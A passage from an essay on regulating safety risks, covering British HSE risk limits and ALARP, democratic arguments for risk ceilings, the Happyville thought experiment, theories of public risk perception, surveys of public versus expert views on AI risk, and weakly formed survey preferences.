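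HSE uses all three but relies on the equity-based criterion for the highest risks. It proposed these limits for the yearly risk of death:

| Who is at risk | Yearly probability | HSE's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | More than 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable |
| A member of the public | More than 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| 50 or more people in one accident at a major industrial site | More than 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |
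| A worker or a member of the public | Less than 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE calls the risks between these limits "tolerable", meaning that society will live with them for the sake of some benefit, provided that someone is controlling them properly. ISO/IEC, unlike HSE, treats "tolerable" as a synonym for "acceptable". The stricter limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Workers may face ten times as much risk, presumably because they get paid and have at least some choice.

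The neighbours' risk of 1 in 500 is 20 times the limit for the public. The company would have to fit the filter or close the plant, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it running. The 200 patients could be such a reason if there were no filter, but they do not justify leaving out a filter that works.

The equity-based criterion also affects whose risk the regulator measures. HSE assesses the risk to hypothetical people in exposed positions, such as a child who is always in the house nearest to a nuclear site. An average would hide the higher risk to such people. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of dying from a gas accident in Britain was only about 1 in 1.5 million, but tenants whose landlords skipped simple safety checks were in much greater danger. HSE also points out that if it measured the risk to actual workers, an employer could keep each worker's exposure short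 by regularly dismissing people and hiring replacements, without making the job safer.

The limit for large accidents protects people even when each person's risk is low. Suppose 500,000 people live near a chemical site that will have an explosion killing 50 of them once every 4,000 years on average. Each resident's yearly risk is only 1 in 40 million, far below the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable, but HSE would still call the site's risk intolerable. Because no resident faces a high risk, the limit cannot rest on individual rights alone. It rests partly on what Parliament and ministers were willing to accept. HSE derived it from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

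The limits for individuals rarely make a difference. HSE says it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming and forestry died from their work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Someone who worked for 45 years right at the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have more than a 4% chance of dying from the job, so the limit protects the right to life only weakly. HSE could also name few activities that Britain had banned outright because nobody could control their risks, such as making or using 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen.

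Most of the protection comes from a separate duty to keep reducing risks that are already below the limit. British law requires many precautions "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained this phrase in a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, which HSE quotes in *ALARP "at a glance"*. A mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave out a precaution only after showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

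Suppose the plant has its filter, and each neighbour's annual risk of death is 1 in 20,000. Among 100 neighbours, 0.005 deaths are expected a year, and a better valve would prevent four fifths of them, or 0.004. HSE used a value of about £1 million for each death prevented, so the valve is worth about £4,000 a year. If it costs £6,000 a year, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but HSE would probably still require it because £6,000 is not grossly more than £4,000. If it cost £400,000 a year, the company could safely refuse to install it.

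Between those figures the law is unclear. HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025) states that the disproportion "must always be gross" but does not define "gross". HSE suggests looking at what other operators did in comparable circumstances. Judges have added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have, so a company at the top of the tolerable range must spend more for each death it prevents than one near the bottom. HSE does not take a company's ability to pay into account. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, any risk that a precaution moves onto other people reduces its benefit.

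The duty also puts the burden of proof on the person who creates the risk, whereas the US Supreme Court put it on the regulator in the benzene case. Much of the difference between the British and American systems may come from who bears this burden rather than from the numbers they use.

HSE admits that regulators who use the equity-based criterion often work from unrealistic worst cases, and may then alarm people or demand disproportionately expensive precautions. Other British officials give ordinary cost-benefit analysis a larger role. In its *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, the UK government describes such analysis as a way to assess how much society wants to devote to reducing risks, and hopes that wider use of it will curb measures whose benefits don't justify their costs. The filter, costing £2 million a year for about £195,000 worth of safety, would be a clear example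 of such a measure.

### Why protecting values can be democratic

Protecting people is not democratic in itself, since a kind dictator could also order the filter. The argument that value-promoting regulation is democratic depends on why anyone should accept losing a vote. One good answer is that a vote treats the losers as equals, because their views counted as much as anyone else's and they can try again next time. But if a majority leaves 100 people with a 1 in 500 yearly risk of death because it prefers cheaper instruments, it does not treat them as equals in the decision that matters most to them, and any who die cannot try again. On this view, a ceiling on individual risk is one of the conditions for a majority's right to decide everything else.

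The dictator also answers to nobody, whereas a democratic regulator acts on commitments that citizens' representatives have made and can revise, and owes the people at risk an explanation they can check. In 1988, on Sir Frank Layfield's recommendation, HSE published the predecessor to its 2001 document, which compared the risks of nuclear power with other risks. HSE wrote that the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how they are controlled. Before extending the method to other industries, it published a draft and received more than 150 responses. A resident who knows that the limit is 1 in 10,000 can demand the figures for a nearby plant or campaign for a lower limit.

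This argument is strongest when a few people bear a high risk, and it weakens as the risk gets smaller and more people share it. Nobody becomes a second-class citizen because her yearly risk is 1 in 200,000 rather than 1 in 400,000. If most people would rather keep their money than pay to halve such a risk, an official who overrides them in the name of fundamental values needs a better reason than equal citizenship. The official also needs a different reason to protect the woman in the detached house from her own battery.

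### Citizens disagree about rights too

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that people disagree about rights as deeply as about anything else. He argues that citizens who all take rights seriously still come to opposite conclusions about what those rights require. If judges settle these disputes, their views count for more than everyone else's, whereas a majority vote at least gives each citizen's judgement the same weight. In the case of the sterilising plant, one citizen may appeal to the neighbours' right to life and another to the patients', and it isn't obvious why an official's answer should prevail.

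Waldron mainly objects to courts striking down legislation. He does not object to a legislature setting a ceiling on risk after a public debate, as Congress did when it chose its standard for toxic materials. His argument applies much more strongly to an agency that reads a ceiling into a vague constitutional right and then refuses to let anyone change it. HSE falls between these cases because it proposed its own numbers but worked under an Act of Parliament and consulted the public.

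Waldron's argument also gives less support to preference-responsive regulation than it first appears to. The citizens he describes vote on what people owe one another, which is the kind of judgement Sagoff distinguished from a shopper's choice. A regulator cannot find such judgements in wage data or in a poll about whether people want to pay for a switch. If citizens voted for a limit of 1 in 10,000, Waldron's argument would support enforcing it even in a town whose residents said they would rather have cheaper electricity.

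The hard case is a majority that votes for no ceiling on risk because its members live far from the plant. Waldron could reply that the vote was wrong but still had authority, since any procedure will sometimes produce injustice, including decisions by judges. That is a serious reply, but in a 2006 article he limited his argument to societies in which most people are committed to individual and minority rights, and these voters seem to have stopped considering what they owe their neighbours. Disagreement over whether the ceiling should be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000 is a good reason to vote on the number, but a weaker reason to let people who bear none of the risk vote to have no ceiling.

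### From a right to a number

A regulator writing a safety requirement needs to know what limit to set, and a right often doesn't specify one. Orwat and colleagues use four examples to make this point about AI systems that sort people, such as by deciding who gets a loan.

The legal formula for human dignity forbids anyone to treat a person as a mere object for other people's goals. A bank that scores applicants using data about other people may violate it, but nobody has developed criteria precise enough for a regulator to decide when a score does. Lawyers also disagree about the right to informational self-determination, which German judges developed. Some take it to mean control over one's own data, while others think it protects people's freedom to form their own identity. Engineers can measure how well a system keeps people anonymous, but that covers only a small part of either idea.

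There are many competing measures of fairness. A developer can try to equalise error rates between groups or judge each person individually, and these aims rest on different ideas of justice. Which errors matter most also depends on the setting. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, and criminal courts about convicting an innocent person. The last example, the common good, is even vaguer. It might cover citizens who give up digital services because they fear surveillance, or who profits from automation, but there is no agreed way to assess either as a risk.

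Orwat and colleagues go further and argue that numerical risk limits can themselves be unjust, because a regulator who accepts that a certain percentage of people will have their rights violated accepts that those people do not have equal moral worth. This is persuasive for a system that regularly makes more mistakes about one ethnic group. It goes too far as a claim about risk in general, because sterilising plants, hospitals and roads all leave some residual risk of death. Accepting that risk does not treat anyone as having less moral worth if everyone is guaranteed the same maximum risk and nobody knows in advance who will be harmed.

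The vagueness objection is also weaker for physical safety than for dignity or fairness. Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that regulators of workplaces and the environment can use data on how much exposure causes how much harm. Deaths are easy to define and fairly easy to count. Still, the benzene dispute showed that such data cannot determine where to set the limit, and HSE did not derive 1 in 1,000 from the right to life. It describes its limits as guidelines that reflect international agreements and as the product of long negotiation. The right to life determines the form of the rule, a ceiling that protects the most exposed person and does not rise when others gain, but the figure is a political choice.

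Preference-responsive regulation produces numbers more readily, but EPA's wide early range for the value of a statistical life also gave officials plenty of discretion. In both approaches, it matters who exercises that discretion. Orwat and colleagues want legislatures to exercise it through a public process. They criticise the EU's AI Act mainly for leaving much of the judgement about acceptable risk to standards bodies and the companies that make and use the systems.

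### Policy before rights

Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in the Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that when a democracy regulates an AI system, it should usually ask what policy the system puts into effect before asking whose rights it violates. They borrow their terms from Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek, who define a policy as an authoritative commitment to a goal or course of action, with guidelines for carrying it out, and a right as a claim that one person can make on the actions of another and enforce in court.

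They have two main reasons. The first is that a right connects two parties, but a change to an AI system affects everybody it classifies. If officials adjust a fraud detector so that it misses fewer cheats, they also change how many honest people it accuses. A judge who hears one claimant's case is badly placed to manage these effects, and may be unable to tell from that case that the system has a problem. The second is that the most important choices often lie outside the software, such as how many staff an agency employs or how easily people can correct a mistake.

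Cuéllar and Huq give the example of MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It falsely accused 40,000 people. For years the agency had only 12 employees to resolve and correct fraud allegations, and some claimants reported calling more than a thousand times a day without getting through. Claimants later won a case on the ground that the state had denied them due process. Cuéllar and Huq say this victory did not address many people's main worry, that the governor was using the system to shrink the welfare state. That policy was harder to challenge because few people could inspect the algorithm.

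This is a good argument against leaving AI regulation to individual lawsuits, but regulation that promotes values doesn't have to rely on them. HSE's ceiling protects the child nearest to the plant without her parents having to sue, and HSE sets it by considering everyone who might be in her position. The ceiling is a policy by Orren and Skowronek's definition, and its goal is to protect a right. Cuéllar and Huq also accept that thinking about rights is useful.

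Asking about policy first also leaves open which policies are good. Michigan had a policy and pursued it effectively. To explain what was wrong with it, a critic has to argue that the state owed honest claimants something, such as a hearing before it labeled them frauds. A regulator who started from that claim could have set a maximum rate of false accusations before the launch and required enough staff to review every accusation.

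## When the public and experts disagree about a danger

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) sets economists and policy analysts a puzzle about an imaginary town of 1,000 adults. The town's cancer rate is above average, and every resident thinks a natural substance in the drinking water may be the reason. Each would truly pay $1,000 a year to remove it. But the ten best risk assessors in the world, several of whom work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, have tested the substance at much higher doses and found no sign that it causes cancer. They admit that nobody could ever prove it harmless, but each would bet their professional reputation that it is. The town's Director of Environmental Protection has explained this skilfully and more than once. The residents distrust all government officials, so they don't believe her and are still frightened.

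Portney asked his readers whether removing the substance would be worth $1 million a year, nothing, or something in between.

### What the Director should do

A Director who follows the residents' present preferences will build a treatment system if it costs less than $1 million a year. A vote, a poll and a study of willingness to pay would all lead her to the same decision. If she follows their considered preferences instead, she won't build it, because residents who believed the assessors would pay nothing for it.

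Protecting life and health gives a value-promoting Director no reason to treat harmless water, but she has no strong reason to refuse either. The residents are unanimous, they would spend their own money, and they would hurt nobody. Adults are free to spend $1,000 a year on things much less sensible than clean water. If the Director has published the assessors' findings and everyone still wants the treatment system, she should probably build it.

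That answer depends heavily on the residents being unanimous. Suppose 300 of them come to believe the assessors. The other 700 can now outvote them and make each of them pay $1,000 a year for nothing, and the minority can fairly complain about the majority's mistake. The mistake also uses up $1 million a year that could pay for a serious search for whatever else may be causing the extra cancers.

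Portney then changed the story so that a company had put the substance in the water and faced a lawsuit. He asked readers who had answered "$1 million" whether they would also make the company pay $1 million a year in damages, though the assessors still found no danger. Saying yes is much harder here. The company may owe the residents something for contaminating their water and frightening them, but it didn't give them cancer. A false belief can justify letting people spend their own money without justifying taking someone else's. Most safety requirements are closer to the lawsuit, because they force a company, its customers or its neighbours to pay.

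In the reverse case, the assessors find that the water gives one resident in 100 a fatal cancer over a 70-year lifetime, but the residents are calm and would pay nothing for treatment. A Director who follows their present preferences leaves the water untreated, and about ten of the 1,000 adults die from it. A Director who follows their considered preferences treats it, as does a value-promoting Director. The risk is about 1 in 7,000 a year, above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. European judges would also expect the Director at least to warn people, as they did in the case of the Istanbul rubbish tip.

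The residents are calm because they don't believe the water is dangerous, so they haven't decided to accept the risk, and their children drink the water too. Both facts weaken an argument that someone who cares about liberty might make, that a warning is enough because adults can buy bottled water.

If the Director fails to build a necessary system, people die, which is worse than the money the town would lose on a useless one before changing its mind. But siding with whoever is more worried is not always safer, because precautions can also kill. People who give up a safe vaccine or power source out of fear often end up with something more dangerous.

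### How people react to regulation

The residents also change their behaviour, for example by drinking less water, and this complicates the Director's choice. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two benevolent Directors, whom they call populist and paternalistic. The populist Director maximises the residents' welfare as judged by their own pessimistic beliefs, and he invests in cleaning the water. The paternalistic Director maximises their welfare as judged by his own beliefs. He knows that the water is harmless, but he may still invest because he has to account for how residents respond to regulation.

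An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a resident's first daily glass of tap water is worth $375 a year to her. Each further glass is worth steadily less, and after six she wants no more. If she weren't afraid, she would drink six glasses a day and get $1,125 of benefit a year. But she believes each daily glass does her $250 of harm a year, so she stops at two, because any more water would be worth less to her than the harm she expects from it.

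The populist Director accepts the resident's beliefs, so he counts her two glasses as $625 of benefit minus $500 of harm, or $125. With treated water she would drink six glasses without fear and get $1,125, so treatment is worth $1,000 to her, the same as in Portney's story. The paternalistic Director thinks the two glasses do her no harm, so she already gets $625. Treatment would still raise this to $1,125, because she would start drinking the other four glasses. He therefore values it at $500 per resident, even though it removes nothing dangerous.

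With 1,000 residents, both Directors will build a system that costs less than $500,000 a year, but only the populist will build one that costs between $500,000 and $1 million. If the fear grows to $375 a glass or more, the residents give up tap water completely. Both Directors then value the treatment at $1,125 per person, so they no longer disagree, even though this is when the residents are most mistaken.

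In the reversed case, each daily glass does $250 of harm a year, but the residents don't know it, so they drink six glasses a day and suffer $1,500 of harm a year. The populist sees no benefit in treatment, while the paternalist values it at $1,500 per resident. In this example, then, the populist regulates more than the paternalist when the public is more worried than the experts, and less when the public is less worried.

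An informed resident in the reversed case would drink only two glasses. The four extra glasses cost her $500 more in harm than they bring in benefit, exactly as much as the frightened resident loses by going without four harmless ones. As long as she drinks some water, the yearly loss from her mistake is:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{(\text{feared harm per glass} - \text{true harm per glass})^2}{125}$$

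Squaring the difference removes its sign, so it doesn't matter whether she fears too much or too little. Salanié and Treich (2002), in *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, similarly found in a general framework that the adjustment a regulator should make often depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk.

A bigger disagreement does not always justify more regulation, though. The example assumes that the residents trust the treatment system. If they distrusted it as much as they distrust the officials who would run it, they would keep drinking two glasses, and the paternalist would lose the reason for building it. Fear can even reduce the value of cleaning water that really is dangerous, because few people drink it.

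More troublingly, the paternalist's reasoning supports building a fake treatment plant. His $500 comes entirely from what residents believe, so a fake that everyone trusted would do just as much good for much less money. To explain why this would be wrong, he has to appeal to a value outside his calculation, namely that citizens need true information to govern themselves. Even a real plant could mislead residents, though less seriously, because they may conclude from the town's spending that the water was dangerous.

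### Why people fear what experts don't

Whether a regulator should give weight to a fear depends partly on what causes the fear. Christiansen and Hallsson compare two psychological theories. According to bounded rationality theory, people try to form accurate beliefs about risks but rely too much on mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which often work well but sometimes fail in predictable ways.

For example, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember or imagine it. They overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder, which they see in the news, and underestimate deaths from heart disease and diabetes. Another shortcut is to let a general feeling about a technology settle every question about it. Someone who has heard only that a technology is very risky will tend to conclude that it also has few benefits.

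There is extensive evidence that people use these shortcuts, and researchers have replicated much of it. There is also some evidence that slower reasoning corrects the errors. People who do well on tests of careful reasoning often make better decisions, and in experiments, time pressure can lead people to make more mistakes. People who rely on intuition are also more likely to believe in homeopathy.

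If this theory is right, many frightened citizens would change their minds if they thought harder, and an official who overrules them is only acting on what they would then believe. Sunstein draws this conclusion, writing that democratic governments "should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". He wants government experts to do cost-benefit analysis. He also supports the American system in which a central office can reject rules proposed by agencies such as EPA and OSHA, partly because he thinks those agencies set their priorities by public fears rather than scientific estimates.

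Cultural cognition theory starts from the fact that people's beliefs about unrelated dangers are correlated, which mental shortcuts don't explain well. An American who denies that humans are warming the planet is also likely to think nuclear power is safe and to oppose gun control. In a 2016 Pew survey, 79% of liberal Democrats and 15% of conservative Republicans accepted human-caused warming. But neither side is further from the scientists on every subject, as we would expect if one side simply relied more on shortcuts.

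Under this theory, people differ in whether they prefer individual and market solutions or collective ones, and in whether they prefer a firm social hierarchy or equality. Someone who prefers markets and hierarchy tends to see environmental regulation as an insult to business leaders and the free market, and so comes to believe that pollution isn't very dangerous. She uses careful reasoning to defend that belief, accepting evidence for it after a brief look and searching hard for faults in the rest.

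The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this with a small table of numbers. For some participants, the table showed how many patients' rashes had got better or worse with and without a new skin cream, and they had to say whether the cream worked. Fewer than half got it right, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics.

Other participants saw the same sort of table, but about crime in cities with and without a new gun-control law. When the data showed that crime had fallen because of the law, liberals tended to get the answer right, especially if they were good with numbers. Conservatives rarely did, and being good with numbers didn't help them. When the data showed that crime had risen, the pattern reversed, except that skill with numbers helped liberals slightly.

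Kahan and his colleagues also found that on subjects such as climate change, fracking and the HPV vaccine, cultural divisions are widest among the most reflective people. Officials may therefore be wrong to assume that people would agree with scientists if they thought harder. Kahan and his co-authors conclude that experts who dismiss the public's view of a danger override people's values as well as their mistakes.

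The theories conflict less than the conclusions their defenders draw from them. Many risks don't divide people along cultural lines. Christiansen and Hallsson report that Americans show no such split over artificial sweeteners, mobile-phone radiation or the MMR vaccine, and that people who know more science are more likely to agree with the experts, whatever group they belong to. Cultural divisions aren't inevitable either, since climate change didn't divide Americans much in the early 1990s, and the HPV vaccine became a cultural issue only after its manufacturer made a series of mistakes. A regulator can find out which theory fits a particular fear by checking whether better-informed people agree more with the experts or disagree more with each other.

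Neither theory explains Happyville very well. The residents aren't divided, and they have heard the evidence several times, but they don't trust the people presenting it. *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism* (Salanié and Treich, 2005) gives lack of credibility as one possible reason why public authorities fail to bring people to a consensus. Distrust isn't always a bias. Someone whose government has lied to her about pollution has good reason not to take its word the next time. The remedy would be better evidence of honesty, such as letting residents choose the laboratory, rather than more lessons about probability.

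### The case against both conclusions

Christiansen and Hallsson accept that governments needn't follow beliefs that conflict with established science, but they think Sunstein's principle achieves less than he hopes. When people say that a risk is serious, they are usually asking for a policy, and a policy preference combines a belief about the facts with a judgement about what matters. A resident of Happyville might agree that the water is almost certainly harmless and still want it treated because purity matters enormously to her. Her demand for treatment therefore doesn't prove that she has made a mistake.

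Psychologists have measured people's estimates of risks directly and found many of them badly wrong. It is harder to decide what an official should do when she knows that a preference rests partly on such an error. If she follows the preference, she acts on the error, but if she ignores it, she also ignores whatever the person cared about. Christiansen and Hallsson call this the responsiveness dilemma. They don't think Sunstein avoids it, because cost-benefit analysis captures only part of what people value.

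Their reply to Kahan and his co-authors is more detailed, because it isn't clear why a belief deserves special respect for expressing a worldview. One possibility is that people would want the same policy whatever they learned. Kahan and his co-authors expect that people who learned that their commitments had biased their view of the evidence would mostly still think those commitments justified their policy. If so, their present and considered preferences are the same, and a regulator can follow the present ones.

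Christiansen and Hallsson doubt this, since there is evidence that when opponents come to agree on the facts, their policy preferences also move closer together. They also argue that a preference no fact could change looks suspicious. If a defender of free markets accepted that a factory's emissions were seriously harming its neighbours' health and still opposed any limit, she would seem not to care about the neighbours. An egalitarian who accepted that the emissions were harmless and still wanted to restrict them would seem to be using safety law against industry in general.

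That is a little unfair to both of them. The first might think lawsuits would protect the neighbours better than regulators would, and the second might think nobody should put anything into shared air without asking. But they can state these reasons openly, and other people can answer them. An official can then decide whether the reasons belong in a safety requirement at all, which she couldn't do while both sides were arguing only about how dangerous the emissions were.

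People may also be unable to change a belief tied to their worldview without changing some of their values. If so, an analyst who combines a person's present values with the true facts would get a preference that nobody has or would ever have. Christiansen and Hallsson agree that this would be a further problem for cost-benefit analysis. But people's present preferences would be no better informed, so this is a reason to let people learn the facts and argue about them, for example in a citizens' assembly, and then to find out what they want.

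The last possibility is that the factual belief itself deserves respect, so that experts override a group's values just by denying it. On this view, a government that adopted exactly the rule the group wanted would still fail to respect the group's values if it said publicly that the danger was small. That is hard to believe. Kahan and Paul Slovic, one of his co-authors, later conceded that they had "overstated" their position if they had seemed to demand respect for every culturally grounded belief, however misguided.

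Kahan has a better idea, which is to present the facts in a way that shows each group how a policy fits its own values. He thinks that public reason, which keeps religion and ideology out of the argument, often fails to reassure the losing side. In one of his experiments, people who favoured markets and firm social ranks were more likely to accept a study showing that existing emission limits were too weak if they had first read that geoengineering (large-scale technological intervention in the climate) was a necessary part of dealing with climate change. A technological solution didn't threaten their view of society, so they could consider the evidence more fairly.

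Officials could abuse this technique. Christiansen and Hallsson discuss a French law that reassured conservatives by allowing abortion only in an "emergency". But the law didn't define an emergency, and nobody could question a woman's statement that she was in one, so conservatives got little beyond the wording. Presenting facts in a way that people can accept is good if the facts are true and the policy is what it seems to be. Reassuring people isn't enough, because the fake treatment plant in Happyville would also have done that.

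### What experts should decide

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens should choose their society's aims, and officials and experts should work out how to achieve them. On this view, Happyville's assessors should judge whether the water causes cancer, but not how much a cancer matters. This division of labour fits both approaches to regulation, since the aims can come from citizens' present wishes or from the rights they have written into law.

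Experts often make choices about aims without noticing, starting with how they measure a risk. Suppose a mine has ten deaths a year among 10,000 workers and produces 10 million tonnes of coal. After it buys new machines, it has six deaths a year among 4,000 workers and produces 12 million tonnes. Deaths per million tonnes have fallen from 1 to 0.5, but deaths per 1,000 workers have risen from 1 to 1.5. Both figures are correct, so someone who says that the mine has become safer has put the coal supply ahead of the danger to each miner.

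The word "negative" in a laboratory report can hide a similar choice. Suppose the Happyville assessors gave 50 mice 1,000 times the residents' dose, and no mouse developed a tumour. By the usual statistical standard, the cancer risk at that dose could still be up to about 6%. If risk falls in proportion to dose, a resident's lifetime risk could be as high as 6 in 100,000. An assessor who calls this "no risk" has judged that 6 in 100,000 is too small to matter.

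Sometimes the hidden judgement doesn't affect the decision. Among 1,000 residents, a lifetime cancer risk of 6 in 100,000 means 0.06 expected cases. A treatment system at $1 million a year would cost $70 million over 70 years, or more than $1 billion for each cancer prevented. The Director can then say that treatment isn't worth it on health grounds even if the most cautious reading of the evidence is right. This suggests that experts should report what follows from each defensible assumption, and that someone who answers to the public should choose between the assumptions when the decision depends on them.

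Portney made the problem easier by having all ten assessors agree. Suppose instead that seven think the water is harmless and three put the lifetime risk at 1 in 200. If the three are right, the water will cause five cancers among the residents, and treatment costs $14 million per cancer prevented, which is close to what American agencies regularly accept for preventing a death. If the Director treats the assessors' votes as probabilities, she expects 1.5 cancers, and preventing each one costs about $47 million. But votes aren't probabilities, because the seven may all have relied on the same study or learned their methods from the same professor.

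The residents' fear deserves more weight here than in the original story, because competent scientists share their belief and it can't be dismissed as a blunder. Christiansen and Hallsson think that public opinion may help to choose between answers when the evidence allows several. They make a related point about legitimacy. If the evidence leaves it open whether gun control saves lives, and each answer suits one group's worldview, the government still has to act on one of them. Neither policy has a better claim to legitimacy, and at least one must be legitimate, so both are. The group that loses the argument therefore hasn't suffered an injustice.

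It can be hard to tell when experts really disagree. A company can usually find one scientist to say that its product is safe, and a campaign group can find one to say that it isn't. Counting the experts on each side is less useful than checking whether the dissenters have published their reasons and whether those reasons have survived criticism from people who wanted to refute them. Whoever makes that judgement may have interests of their own. The economists Viscusi and Gayer give examples of behavioural and political biases affecting government policies too. Replacing the public with officials doesn't remove human error, so the officials have to explain how they reached their decisions.

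### Public and expert views of AI risk

The public seems to be more worried about AI than experts are. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms, including loss of privacy, financial instability, terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought these harms were more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The gap was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood.

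Voters and experts both thought that existential outcomes were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would be much worse. Voters thought existential outcomes were more likely than experts did, and they were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. They were also more likely to want AI development to slow down, while more of the experts wanted it to continue at the same pace or speed up.

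Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't claim to know who is right. The voters may have reacted to frightening subjects like terrorism, as bounded rationality theory would predict. The experts may have been complacent, perhaps because they have reasons to play down dangers their own work could cause. The experts who took part may also not be typical of those invited. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and offered them $50 gift cards, but only 1.5% took part.

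A bigger problem with treating these experts like the assessors in Happyville is that they may not be experts on the harms. Someone who publishes on machine learning knows how to train a model and may have a good idea of what the next one will be able to do, but doesn't necessarily know how terrorists acquire pathogens or how a bank run starts. For many of the 18 harms, the relevant experts would be biologists, economists or people who study war. How fast AI should develop also depends on how much risk people will accept for the sake of new medicines and higher incomes, so it isn't a purely technical question.

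Opinion about AI changes quickly, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, but a later comparison had similar results. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The two groups were much closer on regulation, with slightly under 60% of each worrying more that the government would do too little than too much. A regulator could therefore find support in both groups for stricter rules without first deciding which group estimates the danger better.

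Sunstein's argument for overruling the public is weak when applied to AI catastrophe. It works when experts can show that a fear is mistaken, as they can for a harmless sweetener. Nobody can yet show that voters have overestimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of such events to check their estimates against, and specialists disagree. The voters' wish for slower development is a judgement about how to act under uncertainty, and they have as much right to make it as anyone. Not every fear about AI is reasonable, though. If a biologist can show that a model's instructions for making a pathogen wouldn't work, a regulator should believe her, however many voters fear that model.

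Like the Director in Happyville, a national regulator who wants to follow these voters would also be acting for people who doubt that she is the right person to do it. In the 2024 survey, more than half of both voters and experts wanted international treaties and organisations to manage the risks. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave this to technology companies, and voters trusted national governments even less than the experts did.

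## When the public has weak or unformed views

The residents of Happyville know what they want, even though they are wrong about their water. But on many safety questions, most people have never needed an opinion, and a regulator who asks for one may learn very little from the answer.

### Four kinds of weak preference

A preference can be weak because it is faint, unstable, uninformed or unspecific. A battery owner with a faint preference would rather have the cut-off switch, but wouldn't pay a dollar for it or change her vote over it. An owner with an unstable preference supports the switch in March and opposes it in June, though nothing has happened in between. An owner's preference is uninformed if he opposes the switch because he thinks batteries can't catch fire. It is unspecific if he insists on a "safe" battery but has no view on whether a million batteries may start ten fires a year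 or only one.

A person's views can be weak in one way but not in another. A battery engineer can know a great deal about battery fires and hardly care about them, while a woman whose neighbour's flat burned down may care intensely but have no specific level of acceptable risk in mind.

These kinds of weak or unformed views also call for different responses. A faint preference still counts, so if everyone mildly favours the switch and nobody minds the cost, the regulator should require it. Its faintness matters when it conflicts with something weightier, such as the safety of the tenant upstairs. An uninformed owner can read the fire statistics and answer again. If his answers are unstable, it is arbitrary to follow the one from March and ignore the one from June. If the preference is unspecific, the regulator can follow it by banning batteries that nobody would call safe, but she needs some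 other ground for choosing between ten fires and one.

### Answers without attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964) that many survey answers don't express a real attitude. Researchers had asked the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 we would expect if everyone had tossed a coin. We would see 13 if 6 people had fixed opinions and the other 14 tossed coins, because 7 of those 14 would repeat their answer by chance.

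If people were slowly changing their minds, their answers would differ more from their original ones after four years than after two. On this question they didn't, so Converse concluded that a small part of the public had firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. He later called the random answers "non-attitudes".

Other researchers thought Converse had blamed the public for flaws in the survey questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that someone with a steady, moderate view could answer a vague question either way, and when he corrected for this statistically, opinions looked much more stable. John Zaller suggested in 1992 that most people hold several conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind first. A regulator needs better questions if Achen is right, but they may not help if Zaller is, because people's answers will still depend on what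 the regulator mentioned just before asking.

When people without real opinions answer a poll at random and split evenly, the poll understates how one-sided the real opinions are but still shows which side is ahead. If 200 of 1,000 people have real opinions, 140 of those favour a rule, and the other 800 split evenly, the poll shows 54% support. But anything that pushes the random answers one way can reverse the result. If 140 of the 200 oppose the rule, and the order of the options leads 56% of the others to favour it, the poll shows 51% support. A regulator who follows that majority would adopt a rule that most people with real opinions oppose, because of the order of the options in her questionnaire.

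### Preferences made by the question

Later experiments showed that the wording of a question can greatly change people's answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) told participants about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

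In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds dying in waste-oil ponds. On average, those told the measure would save 2,000 birds offered $80, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. The participants apparently wanted to save birds but had no preference about how many. This is a problem for setting safety requirements by survey, because a regulator needs to know how many deaths to prevent.

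When a choice is unfamiliar, people often have no existing preference to report, so they build one on the spot from whatever the question provides. Paul Slovic called this "the construction of preference". Almost everyone would have to construct a preference if asked how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster progress in medicine.

A constructed preference can still have value. If people give the same answer however the question is put, it hardly matters that they worked it out a moment ago. A regulator can therefore vary the wording, the order and the amount of information to see which answers stay the same.

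### What people want from AI regulation

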